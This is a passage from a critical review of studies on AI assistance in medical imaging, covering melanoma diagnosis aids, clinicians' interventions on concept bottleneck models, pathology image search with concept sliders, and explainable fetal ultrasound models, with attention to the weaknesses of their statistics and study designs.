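Even AI advice without explanations has had little prospective testing. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, searched for prospective melanoma studies up to July 2025 and found 11 eligible ones, only one of which gave usable figures for dermatologists working with AI. In that study, 22 dermatologists examined 228 lesions, 38 of them melanomas, with a program that returned a malignancy score. With the score, they detected 91.9% of the melanomas, up from 84.2% without it, and correctly ruled out melanoma in 83.7% of the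 other lesions, up from 72.1%. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, add that unnecessary removals of harmless moles fell by 19.2%. The dermatologists always gave their own assessment first, so this study too had a fixed order, but it involved real patients and the improvement came from a score without an explanation.

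MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* describes a Dutch trial of nearly 20,000 people, some of whom got free access to an AI app for checking their skin. After a year, those with the app were no more likely to have a skin cancer diagnosis than those without it, and they had made more healthcare visits for harmless lesions. The trial involved patients rather than dermatologists and did not test explanations, but it suggests that a good score on images need not lead to more cancers being found.

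Newer systems with concept explanations have mostly had much weaker tests than the two DKFZ experiments. *VL-MedGuide* (2025) and *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) each report favourable ratings from three dermatologists who reviewed the system's output. Neither measured whether the explanations improved the dermatologists' diagnoses.

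*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of explanations across medical imaging, reports more positive results. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies, and trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. However, one of its examples is a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, and this rise combines the effect of the AI's diagnosis with that of the explanation.

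In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used the diagnoses that participants in the 2024 experiment had made without AI to simulate an alternative to AI advice. In their scheme, a doctor and the AI diagnose the lesion independently. If they disagree, a second doctor who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Accuracy was about three points higher than with AI advice, whereas adding explanations to the advice had brought no improvement.

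The scheme's expected accuracy is simple to compute if doctors and AI make their mistakes independently. With $p_H$ for a doctor's accuracy and $p_{AI}$ for the AI's,

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The three terms cover the cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right, where only the first doctor is right and the second doctor agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second doctor agrees with it. For $p_H = 0.66$ and $p_{AI} = 0.80$, the sum is about 0.79. The simulated gain implies that the real figure is nearer 0.75, which fits the finding that doctors and AI err on the same difficult lesions.

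A second doctor costs money and time, and in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, from skin lesions to fake hotel reviews, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. Their analysis also suggests why AI advice helps less than it could. People who disagreed with the AI mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. On average, they switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Explanations would be useful if they helped people tell when the AI was right, but Berger and colleagues found no clear sign of this across the datasets that included explanations.

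## Letting clinicians correct or adjust the concepts

The dermatologists in the two DKFZ experiments could read the signs the AI had detected but could not change them. A concept bottleneck model lets users make such changes, which are called concept interventions. The high hopes for these interventions come mostly from simulations in which a program made the corrections. In the few experiments with real users, people often corrected the right concepts, but it is much less clear whether their decisions improved.

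### Corrections from an answer key

Koh and colleagues tested interventions on their knee x-rays and bird photographs in 2020. On the x-rays, they replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one at a time, in an order chosen using other images. Replacing two of the ten values cut the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird model also improved substantially, but only after several groups of corrections, partly because the program picked the groups at random.

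The corrections came from an "oracle", a program that looks up the recorded value of a concept. Koh and colleagues thought a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but wrote that showing this would require more careful human studies. They called the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes. They had also given all birds of a species the same concept labels, so a corrected wing colour described the species and not necessarily the bird in the photograph. Such a correction indicates the right species more reliably than a birdwatcher's description could.

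Even perfect corrections can make a model less accurate. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model to put far more weight on grading accurately than on predicting the concepts. When they replaced its concept scores with the true values, its error rose slightly. The scores didn't match the concepts they were named after, and the second part of the model had learned to work with them anyway.

Later work on medical models has mostly continued to simulate the user. In *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024) imitated a clinician by replacing all the concepts their system had detected in skin lesions with the recorded ones. Balanced accuracy rose by 4.5 to 20.6 points. But the system had described the lesions with ten general words such as "black" and "tiny", while the replacements appear to have been each dataset's own clinical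 terms, so the vocabulary changed along with the values. For one dataset, those terms match the list that Chanda and colleagues drew up, including "melanoma simulator". Chanda's dermatologists applied that list already knowing the diagnosis, which a clinician correcting a new case would not know.

*NeRD* (2026) corrected concepts only in 73 skin images that the model had already misdiagnosed, which raised accuracy from 80.76% to 85.82%. The paper calls this realistic because clinicians would review only flagged, high-risk cases. But a clinic cannot flag exactly the cases that the model gets wrong, and correcting only those cases could never turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. If the test set had 395 images, which would fit these percentages, using the true concept values fixed only 20 of the 73 wrong diagnoses. *TRACE* (2026), a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment,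 also took its corrections from recorded labels.

### Why a clinician's corrections differ

Unlike an oracle, which has a value for every concept, a clinician has to notice an error before correcting it, and may put effort into correcting a concept that barely affects the diagnosis.

Clinicians can also get a concept wrong, or at least disagree about it. Doctors in the first DKFZ experiment often chose different signs for the same lesion, so one doctor's correction would often look like a mistake to another. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark that uses invented robots instead of patients, perfect corrections to every concept raised a standard bottleneck model's accuracy from 83.9% to 97.3%, but imperfect corrections labelled "expert" raised it only to 90.6%. In a different type of concept model, the "expert" corrections reduced accuracy from 87.5% to 84.9%.

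*Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) tested correct and incorrect changes to the concepts in a skin diagnosis model. Correcting 18 concepts raised accuracy by 8.8 points to 82.8%, and inserting wrong values made the errors larger. The paper reasonably treats this as evidence that the concepts determine the diagnosis, but it also means that a clinician's mistake about a concept directly affects the diagnosis.

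Even when a clinician and a model identify the same concepts in an image, they may weigh them differently. A dermatologist who regards white lines as decisive will expect the diagnosis to change when she adds them to the model's list of concepts. If the model has learned to give white lines little weight, the diagnosis will stay the same, and she will have to decide whether to trust the model or her training.

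### Twelve experts with sliders

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested concept-based models with users in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In their expert study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's answer and its scores for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each concept had a slider for setting its score from 0 to 1, and the model's answer updated immediately. One of the two groups also saw heat maps. The model was right on 88.5% of its test images but on 70% of the images in the study.

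Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders, and two of them made almost 60 of the 93 interventions. The interventions affected 32 of the 120 diagnoses. About half looked like corrections, in which the expert moved a score once, to near 0 or 1. In the rest, experts tried intermediate values or moved the same slider repeatedly, perhaps to see how the model would react.

The experts' final accuracy was 78.3%. Those who used the sliders got 55 of 70 diagnoses right (78.6%), and those who did not got 39 of 50 right (78.0%). Both figures are above the model's 70%, but nobody worked without AI, so the study cannot show whether the model improved or reduced the experts' accuracy.

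Furby and colleagues drew the more favourable conclusion that interventions help people calibrate their trust in the model, and that people who don't intervene trust it too much. They based this on how often the experts agreed with the model. When experts had intervened, their diagnosis matched the model's first answer 65.6% of the time, close to the model's accuracy of 70%. When they had not intervened, their diagnosis matched it 81.8% of the time.

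But the experts chose when to intervene, and an obvious reason to move a slider is that the model's answer looks wrong. An expert who diagnoses keratosis when the model predicts melanoma has more reason to examine the concepts than one who agrees with the model. If disagreement prompted the interventions, the same gap would appear even when the sliders had no effect on anyone's judgement.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly choosing which images have working sliders. In this study every expert had sliders for every image, so the 81.8% describes diagnoses in which experts had sliders but did not use them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* points out that the study also had no group that saw only the model's answer and no group that saw concepts they could not change.

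The statistical evidence is also weak. The two rates correspond to 21 of 32 diagnoses and 72 of 88. The reported p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test on the same counts gives about 0.06. The reported test also appears to treat the 120 diagnoses as independent, although 12 people made them.

Experts can agree with the model about as often as it is correct without having calibrated trust, because they may be accepting many of its wrong answers. If all the experts saw the same ten images and chose between two diagnoses, the published averages imply that they followed about 75 of the model's 84 correct answers and about 18, or half, of its 36 wrong ones. A claim about calibration would need these figures separately for diagnoses with and without interventions.

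Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose by almost 13 points, to 78.1%, after experts intervened. The 78.1% counts a match with either the model's first answer or an answer it gave after the expert had moved the sliders. Because there are only two possible diagnoses, an expert who moves the sliders until the answer flips will match one of the two answers whatever they decide. Agreement with the model's last answer was 65.6%, the same as with its first.

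### Blackjack, emails and sparrows

Furby and colleagues' other study had more of the necessary comparison groups, but it used a card game. In it, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack. In 14 of the games, a model recommended taking another card, stopping or giving up the hand. The model's concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the concepts, a third also had sliders, and a fourth had all of these plus heat maps. In each group, half of the players had an accurate model and half had a less accurate one.

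Players who saw concepts chose the best move more often than those who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042, one-tailed). The rates were 91.0% versus 84.6% with the accurate model, and 81.4% versus 78.1% with the other model. Players who intervened using the sliders did not differ significantly in accuracy from players who had no sliders (p = 0.27) or from those who had sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195).

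The article uses the wrong accuracy figures when it compares players' agreement with the models' accuracy. It gives the accuracies as 99.8% and 96.4%, but its own description of the models lists those as the shares of concepts they got right, and says their recommendations were right 98.9% and 81.3% of the time. Players agreed with the less accurate model 74.6% of the time, which suggests strong distrust when compared with 96.4% but only mild caution when compared with 81.3%.

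The gap between 96.4% and 81.3% also shows that high concept accuracy can hide serious errors. The model probably makes many yes-or-no predictions about the cards, and the correct answer to most of them is "no". If it misidentifies one card, most of its predictions are still right, but the recommended move may be wrong.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran a larger and better-controlled test in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. They analysed data from 705 lay people, who judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person judged ten items, and the AI was right on eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of support, which produced these accuracies:

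| | No AI | AI's label | Label and fixed concepts | Label and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did better than people without AI in both tasks, but not significantly better than people who saw only the AI's label. Letting people edit the concepts added at most one point. On the emails that the AI misjudged, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Explanations are supposed to help people catch the AI's mistakes in this way, but they did not do so in the sparrow task.

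Participants mostly edited the concepts that needed correcting. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts the AI had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. In the email task, where some concepts, such as "time pressure", are debatable, the figures were 22% and 9%. In both tasks, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

Participants answered correctly for 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the sparrows for which they did not. For emails, the two figures were nearly the same (82% and 83%). When Bogani and colleagues excluded participants who never edited anything, sparrow-task accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% with the label alone (p = 0.049).

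They acknowledge that the people who edited concepts may have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains the whole gain, because leaving out the same kind of people made no difference for emails. That is not very convincing, since extra care may help people judge whether a bird has a striped chest but not whether an email sounds urgent. Removing the least engaged people from one group but not the others also undoes the random assignment.

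### More accurate concepts, no better answer

In the expert study, the interventions left the concept scores as accurate as before or made them more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. This seems odd for a model that bases its diagnosis on those scores. The invented lesion from the introduction, to which the model gave a 70% chance of melanoma, shows how it can happen. Suppose that the lesion is a melanoma and has grey patterns, but that its border is regular and the model was wrong to call it irregular. The dermatologist sets the border score to 0:

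$$z = 2.0 \times 0.9 + 2.5 \times 0.2 + 1.5 \times 0 - 2.5 = -0.2$$

The probability falls to 0.45, and the model now misclassifies the melanoma as a mole, even though all three concepts are correct. With these weights, grey patterns alone are not enough for a diagnosis of melanoma, and the mistake about the border had hidden this.

Only 14 of the experts' 93 interventions changed the model's diagnosis. If a concept has a small weight, or the other scores strongly favor one diagnosis, correcting the concept leaves the sum on the same side of the threshold. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model relied on different concepts from those the experts thought important.

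Experts and players may also move a slider just to see what happens, and leave behind a value they don't believe. With the accurate Blackjack model, players' changes at first made some measures of concept accuracy worse, which Furby and colleagues interpret as exploration. The main exception to the disappointing results was the less accurate Blackjack model, whose recommendations improved or stayed the same after interventions. The researchers had weakened this model by training it on cards with a different design, so many of its bad recommendations probably came from misread cards, which players could easily correct. Interventions are most likely to help when the model gets the concepts wrong but combines them with the right rule.

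A doctor's corrections to a chest x-ray model improved its explanations but not its diagnoses. *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that detects concepts by comparing parts of an x-ray with stored examples. The doctor reviewed the 1,400 examples and removed 14. Afterwards, in tuberculosis cases, the point highlighted as the model's main reason lay inside the diseased area 79.5% of the time, up from 60.9%. But the model's macro F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 94.4 to 94.0. Huy and colleagues suggest that some of the original model's performance came from shortcuts, features that happen to accompany a disease in the training images.

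They also had a medical student correct the model case by case, which is rare in this literature. The student stepped in only when the probabilities of the model's two most likely diagnoses differed by less than 0.3. A clinic could apply this rule, unlike the one in *NeRD*, because it doesn't require knowing the right diagnosis. Macro F1 rose from 94.4 to 95.1 when the student rejected concepts they considered absent, to 94.7 when they drew boxes around regions to use or ignore, and to 94.9 when they did both. These figures come from one student and describe the model's diagnoses after the student's input, not whether the student would have diagnosed better with the model than without it.

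### Steering an image search

Concept sliders can also be useful when there is no AI diagnosis to correct. Pathologists who are unsure how to grade a cancer often look for similar past cases. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) at Google gave pathologists these sliders in SMILY, a search tool they built. SMILY takes an image of tissue and finds the most similar images from patients whose diagnosis is known. But the network's measure of similarity may not suit the pathologist's question. For example, a pathologist interested in the glands may get images that resemble the query mainly in their inflammation.

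A slider named "fused glands" lets the pathologist ask for more or less of that feature. It uses the concept activation vectors that Kim and colleagues introduced. The network represents each image as a point, given by 128 numbers, and the slider moves the query's point $q$ along the concept vector $v_C$ by an amount $s$:

$$q' = q + s\,v_C$$

SMILY then returns the images closest to $q'$. Suppose each image were represented by two numbers instead of 128, with the query at (1.0, 2.0) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8). If the pathologist sets the slider to 0.5, the query moves to (1.3, 2.4), and the closest match changes from a stored image at (0.9, 1.9) to one at (1.4, 2.5).

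Two pathologists labelled 100 images as examples for the vectors, though about 20 were enough to produce nearly the same vector as the full set. Pathologists who did not know which results came from a slider rated the presence of the requested concept at 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it. However, when another pathologist had to guess what the fused-glands vector represented, they named three other features as well. At its maximum setting, the slider sometimes returned harmless tissue whose small dots looked like fused glands.

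In the main experiment, 12 pathologists assessed six prostate images that had received conflicting diagnoses in the past. Each pathologist used SMILY for three images and a conventional search, which simply listed the most similar images, for the other three. The researchers randomised the order. All ratings below are on a seven-point scale, and all the differences were statistically significant:

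| | Conventional search | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust in its benevolence | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Would use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy (p = 0.55) or their confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.7). Cai and colleagues describe these results as higher usefulness and trust without a loss of accuracy. However, with only 36 assessments per search tool, the experiment could have missed a real gain or loss in accuracy, and they note that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

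The ratings also can't be credited to the sliders alone, because SMILY let pathologists refine a search by cropping the image or picking good examples from the results as well. A slider adjustment took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for picking examples. Some pathologists used the fused-glands slider to view a range from separate to fused glands and judge where their own case belonged. Gland fusion helps distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 cancer. When a result surprised them, other pathologists used the tools to remove a feature they thought had misled the algorithm, then searched again to find out whether the algorithm had made a mistake or they had overlooked something.

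Cai and colleagues warn that this freedom could encourage confirmation bias. A pathologist who suspects grade 4 might move the fused-glands slider up and see more grade 4 images appear. Some participants said they were reassured by seeing more similar images in the category they suspected. But in this example, the new images appear because the pathologist asked for fused glands, so they add no evidence about the patient's tissue. One participant worried about how much of the response was their own "subjective interpretation". The researchers found no sign that SMILY made decisions worse, but they suggest that such tools could point out searches the user has not tried, or alert the user when a search strengthens the case for a different diagnosis.

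## Fetal ultrasound: feedback on the scan and explanations of an estimate

In ultrasound, the user can change the image in response to feedback, whereas a dermatologist who adjusts a concept score with a slider still has the same photograph. The person scanning holds a probe against the mother's abdomen, watches a live picture and freezes it at the right moment. If a program reports that a landmark is missing, they can move the probe and look for it. Researchers in Copenhagen built a concept bottleneck model to give this kind of feedback, but they have not yet published a test of whether it improves scans. In Oxford, Nicolson and colleagues studied explanations of an estimate of fetal age. They measured people's estimates and found no clear benefit from the explanations.

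### Three stages from image to verdict

Clinicians monitor a fetus's growth by measuring its head, abdomen and thigh bone (femur) and estimating its weight from these measurements. Each measurement needs a standard plane, a slice through the body that shows agreed landmarks. If the slice is tilted or the end of the bone is blurred, the measurement and the estimated weight will be inaccurate. International guidelines set criteria for each plane. For the femur, both ends of the bone must be clearly visible, and the bone must lie at less than 45° to the horizontal and fill more than half the image. The clinician must also correctly place the calipers, the markers between which the machine measures.

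Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, turned these criteria into a progressive concept bottleneck model, which has three stages where the usual design has two:

$$y = f(l(g(x)))$$

1. The first stage, $g$, outlines the anatomical structures in the image $x$. For every structure, it gives each pixel a probability of belonging to it and multiplies the image by these probabilities, which leaves a picture of the structure with its surroundings faded out.
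2. The second stage, $l$, takes these cut-outs and scores 27 properties. Some are yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the head is symmetrical, and others grade how visible a landmark is from 0 to 10.
3. The third stage, $f$, turns the scores into a verdict on which plane the image shows and whether it meets the standard.

Suppose a femur lies at 20° and both its ends are sharp, but it fills only a third of the image. The user can see from the outline which bone the model found, and from the low size score that zooming in may help.

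The cut-outs make it harder for the model to score a landmark using other parts of the image. Lin and colleagues tested this by painting over organs with nearby texture and having the model grade the missing organ's visibility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the umbilical vein was painted over, its average score was 0.15 from an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.02 from the progressive model. Both models failed on the stomach, scoring it 0.68 and 0.54 respectively. A sonographer could therefore read that the stomach, which a proper abdominal plane must show, is visible when it isn't.

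Lin and colleagues trained the stages separately, each on the true values from the stage before, to prevent leakage. They tested the model on images of the three growth planes and the mother's cervix. It classified 88.6% correctly, against 88.2% for a comparable network without concepts. The gain was larger when every class counted equally, at 66.5% against 58.8%. A version with outlines but no named properties scored 89.9% overall and 63.1% with classes counted equally, so naming the properties slightly lowered overall accuracy but helped with the rarer classes.

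The last stage is a small neural network, which is harder to follow than the weighted sum in the introduction's melanoma example. The display can list the scores but not how much each one affected the result. If an image of the head fails with middling scores for both symmetry and the thalamus, a landmark deep in the brain, the sonographer cannot tell which to fix first.

### What the clinical validation measured

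Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, adapted the model to the head, abdomen and femur. Their version computes a structure's angle and size directly from its outline, so a user can check those two concepts by eye. They developed it with 3,342 labelled images from 17 Danish hospitals and added 6,010 images of other views, such as the spine or feet, to teach it to recognise irrelevant frames.

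The model classified 96.3% of the test images correctly. That figure flatters it, because nearly two thirds of the images in the whole collection were the irrelevant views, which it recognised almost perfectly. Someone using it during a scan would mainly want to know whether to believe it when it approves an image:

| Plane | Standard planes that the model recognised | "Standard plane" verdicts that were right |
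|---|---|---|
| Femur | 97% | 92% |
| Abdomen | 87% | 73% |
| Head | 96% | 57% |

When the model approved an image of the head, it was wrong 43% of the time. Good head images were probably scarce in the test set, as they were in Lin and colleagues' data, which makes false approvals a larger share of all approvals. Even so, a sonographer who trusted the model's approval would often stop looking for a better image too early.

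In the prospective part of their study, Bashir and colleagues recorded complete growth scans of 122 women at two hospitals and used 100 of the recordings. Fetal medicine specialists and sonographers, classed as experts, performed 78 of these scans, and obstetricians and trainees performed the other 22. The model analysed the recordings afterwards and selected the frame with the highest confidence score for each plane. Then 36 experts compared that frame with the one the clinician had saved, without knowing which was which. They preferred the clinician's image in 24.5% of their judgements and the model's in 22.8%, and saw no difference in quality in the rest.

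The experts also judged whether each image met the guidelines. For the femur, the clinicians' images passed more often than the model's (63% against 55%). For the head, only 23% of the clinicians' images and 20% of the model's passed. So feedback could improve many of these images, unless the guidelines are stricter than good measurement requires.

Two experts then checked the model's outlines and explanations on 120 images. They accepted all the outlines for 83.3% of the images and all the explanations for 74.2%.

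Finally, 46 clinicians from six hospitals looked at 12 images each, some good and some poor, and rated whether the feedback was useful:

| Raters | Found outlines useful | Found explanations useful |
|---|---|---|
| 14 experts | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| 18 obstetricians | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| 14 trainees | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| All 46 | 72.4% | 75.0% |

Trainees, who have the most to learn, found the explanations useful least often. Raters also found the feedback less useful when the image was poor, which is when a person scanning would need it. Neither result rules out a benefit. The raters were judging finished images, so they could not try out the advice while scanning. Bashir and colleagues also point out that people who like such feedback do not necessarily gain from it. The raters had volunteered, so the sample may have favoured clinicians interested in AI.

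The model's confidence reflected the skill of the person scanning. For the femur, it averaged 0.75 on images saved by experts and 0.44 on those saved by non-experts, and the gaps for the other two planes were also significant. Each woman had only one scan, so differences between patients may have contributed. A score like this could help teachers track a trainee's progress, but this finding doesn't show that reading the explanations would help the trainee improve. Bashir and colleagues did not test whether the model improved clinicians' scans or patients' outcomes.

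### Running the model beside the scanner

Members of the same group showed the model's output to people while they were scanning, in a small pilot at Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (Wong, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) describes the equipment. Hospitals often do not let researchers install experimental software on a medical device, so the team used only the video signal that the scanner sends to an external screen. A converter box passes this signal to a small computer, which reads it as webcam input. The computer runs the model and sends the results wirelessly to a web page on a tablet next to the scanner. All the processing happens in the room. The model and the video recorder run in separate software containers, so if the model crashes, the recording continues and the model restarts automatically.

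The computer that met the hospital's safety standards had no dedicated graphics card and took 1.23 seconds to process a frame, compared with 0.31 seconds on a workstation that had one. The tablet therefore gave the student feedback on the probe's position from more than a second earlier. Students asked for a faster display so that they could move the probe more quickly.

Six medical students scanned two volunteer patients. Two students saw the model's full explanations, two saw only whether they were at or near a standard plane, and two worked without the model. One of the students with explanations found it helpful to know which landmarks were visible, and the other was neutral. One student in each of the other two groups had trouble working out what their images lacked, which the explanations should show.

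But all four students who used the model struggled to identify the plane they were looking at. They ended up moving the probe blindly until the tablet indicated a standard plane. Three of them wanted directions for moving the probe. Knowing that the thalamus is missing does not help much if you don't know which way to tilt the probe to find it.

The two experienced users behaved differently. An obstetrician saved several promising images during the scan and reviewed the model's explanations afterwards to choose the best images for the report. A sonographer mostly relied on their own judgement but thought the system could help beginners. The pilot had only two students in each condition and did not measure image quality, so it can do little more than suggest how people might use such feedback.

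### An estimate with pictures for reasons

Nicolson and colleagues gave nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician a less familiar task. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it and consulting a growth chart. In this study, the participants had to judge the age by eye from one image of the head, with fetuses ranging from 13 to 42 weeks. No clinician trains for this, so the participants were the best-qualified people available but not experts at it.

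The model used prototypes, which are closely related to concepts but distinct from them. It compared parts of the new image with 65 stored parts of training images, then weighted the similarities to choose one of 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. A bottleneck model calculates its answer in a similar way, but its scores have names. The display marked the matching regions and showed four prototypes, which on average accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning. A poor result with unnamed prototypes doesn't show that named features would fail. Prototype explanations also aren't guaranteed to be faithful. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 medical imaging papers that use prototypes and found that 26 offered explicit explanations of this sort, of which only four tested whether the explanations were faithful.

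| | Unaided | AI's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm", 1 to 5 | | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm", 1 to 5 | | 2.50 | 3.10 |

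Seeing the AI's estimate cut participants' mean error by about a third (p = 0.008), and adding explanations cut it by another 1.4 days (p = 0.6). Between the last two columns, only the rise in confidence was statistically significant (p = 0.014), and it was 0.06 points on a five-point scale. As in the first melanoma experiment, people with explanations were more confident without being measurably more accurate, although here their trust, if anything, went down. The AI alone had a mean error of 9.4 days, so participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates.

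The p-value of 0.6 comes from a test that treats the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. A paired test, which compares each participant with themselves, is usually more sensitive. A paired test on the ten individual changes that Nicolson and colleagues published gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Ten people are too few to tell whether the explanations had no effect or helped by several days.

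### Measuring appropriate reliance

A diagnosis is right or wrong, but an estimate of age is always off by some amount, so there is no obvious point at which a participant should reject it. Nicolson and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by comparing the AI with the participant. Let $t$ be the true age, $a$ the AI's estimate, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the participant's estimates before and after seeing the AI's output. Two yes-or-no values describe each case:

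$$R = 1 \text{ if } |p_2 - a| < |p_1 - a|, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$E = 1 \text{ if } |a - t| < |p_1 - t|, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$R$ is 1 if the participant moved closer to the AI's estimate and 0 otherwise. $E$ is 1 if the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's initial estimate and 0 otherwise. Reliance is appropriate when $R = E$. Under-reliance means ignoring better advice ($R = 0$, $E = 1$), and overreliance means following worse advice ($R = 1$, $E = 0$).

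Suppose a fetus is 24 weeks old, a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks and the AI estimates 23. If she moves to 21, the measure counts her reliance as appropriate, although she is still three weeks off. It would count a move to 20.1 the same way, because it doesn't account for how far she moves. It can also count an improvement as overreliance. If she first estimates 25, the AI estimates 21 and she settles on 24.5, she has halved her error, but the measure records overreliance because the AI was further from the truth than her first estimate. Nicolson and colleagues accept this because they want to judge whether relying on the AI was justified, not how accurate the final estimate was.

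A more serious problem is that the AI was much better than its users. Its average error was less than half that of unaided participants, so following it must often have been the right choice. A participant who moved towards it every time would probably have scored well without judging when it was right. The rise from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not significant (p = 0.3), would therefore be hard to interpret even if it were real. The split between the two kinds of mistake is more informative. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as overreliance, so the participants' main problem was ignoring the AI when they should have followed it.

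### Ten people, ten reactions

Six participants had smaller errors with explanations than with the estimate alone, and four had larger ones. The changes ranged from a 7.1-day decrease in error to a 4.6-day increase.

One of the two participants who improved most agreed with the AI on 49% of images when they saw only its estimate, and on 98% when they also saw explanations. This participant wrote that seeing which area the model was using had improved their trust and understanding. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. They wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and they stopped revealing its estimates. Both changes in accuracy probably came from how often the participants followed the AI, which estimated better than they did. Neither account suggests that the explanations helped the participant tell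 the AI's good estimates from its bad ones.

One participant could not understand why the explanations referred to fetuses of completely different ages. Another found that the marked regions were often unrelated to the image in question. A third thought explanations were unnecessary if the algorithm had been proven accurate. None of the ten participants had used heat maps for image analysis before.

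In his thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) concluded that explanations can reduce trust and performance when they don't match how users reason. The comments make this plausible, but the fall in trust was not significant for any of the statements that participants rated. One way to test the idea would be to give concept explanations of the estimates, using the features that participants named in the first stage (an average of 2.8 per image).

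Participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve (correlation −0.74 between the rating and the change in error, p = 0.014). Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. It is also unclear how much of the variation was just the normal change in a person's error from one session to the next, because nobody repeated the second stage without explanations. Two participants agreed with the AI on every image in both stages, yet their errors still changed by 1.1 and 0.4 days.

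### Moving the probe or moving a number

A sonographer who reads that one end of the femur is missing from the image can tilt the probe and see within seconds whether it appears. This improves the image and also tests the explanation, because the model was wrong if the end was already visible. Participants in the Oxford study could not check an explanation this way. They could judge whether one patch of skull looked like another, but they could not tell from this how old the fetus was. They could only use the explanation to move their estimate towards the AI's or away from it. If explanations help when they are easy to verify, as some experiments outside medicine suggest, feedback on a scan should be more likely to help than an explanation of an estimate.

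It also leaves the clinician doing the work. In *Risks of automation in medicine*, Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard (2026) cite research on aircraft cockpits which concluded that people make poor backups for computers, and that computers should instead monitor people and flag their mistakes. Two of the three also worked on the Copenhagen model, so they have an interest in the idea. All three regard training as an especially desirable use of AI because it strengthens clinicians' skills, and they point to a study in which trainees with automated support met screening standards after fewer rounds of practice.

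There is some evidence that scans improve when software checks them. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* describes an AI quality-control system in 34 Chinese hospitals, where the share of first-trimester scans that met the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1% over three years. Other changes during that time may have contributed to the rise, and nobody has yet linked the better images to better outcomes for babies.

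However, none of this separates the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict alone, because a bare "not a standard plane" is also a reason to keep moving the probe. The explanation adds only what to look for, which may help a fairly narrow group. The students in the pilot didn't know how to find a missing landmark, and an experienced sonographer can usually see that it is missing. The people most likely to benefit are those in between, who can steer the probe but overlook a criterion. Being able to act on the feedback also helps mainly when the feedback is critical. A sonographer loses a few seconds if she is wrongly told that something is missing, but has no reason to look again if she is wrongly told that the image is fine.

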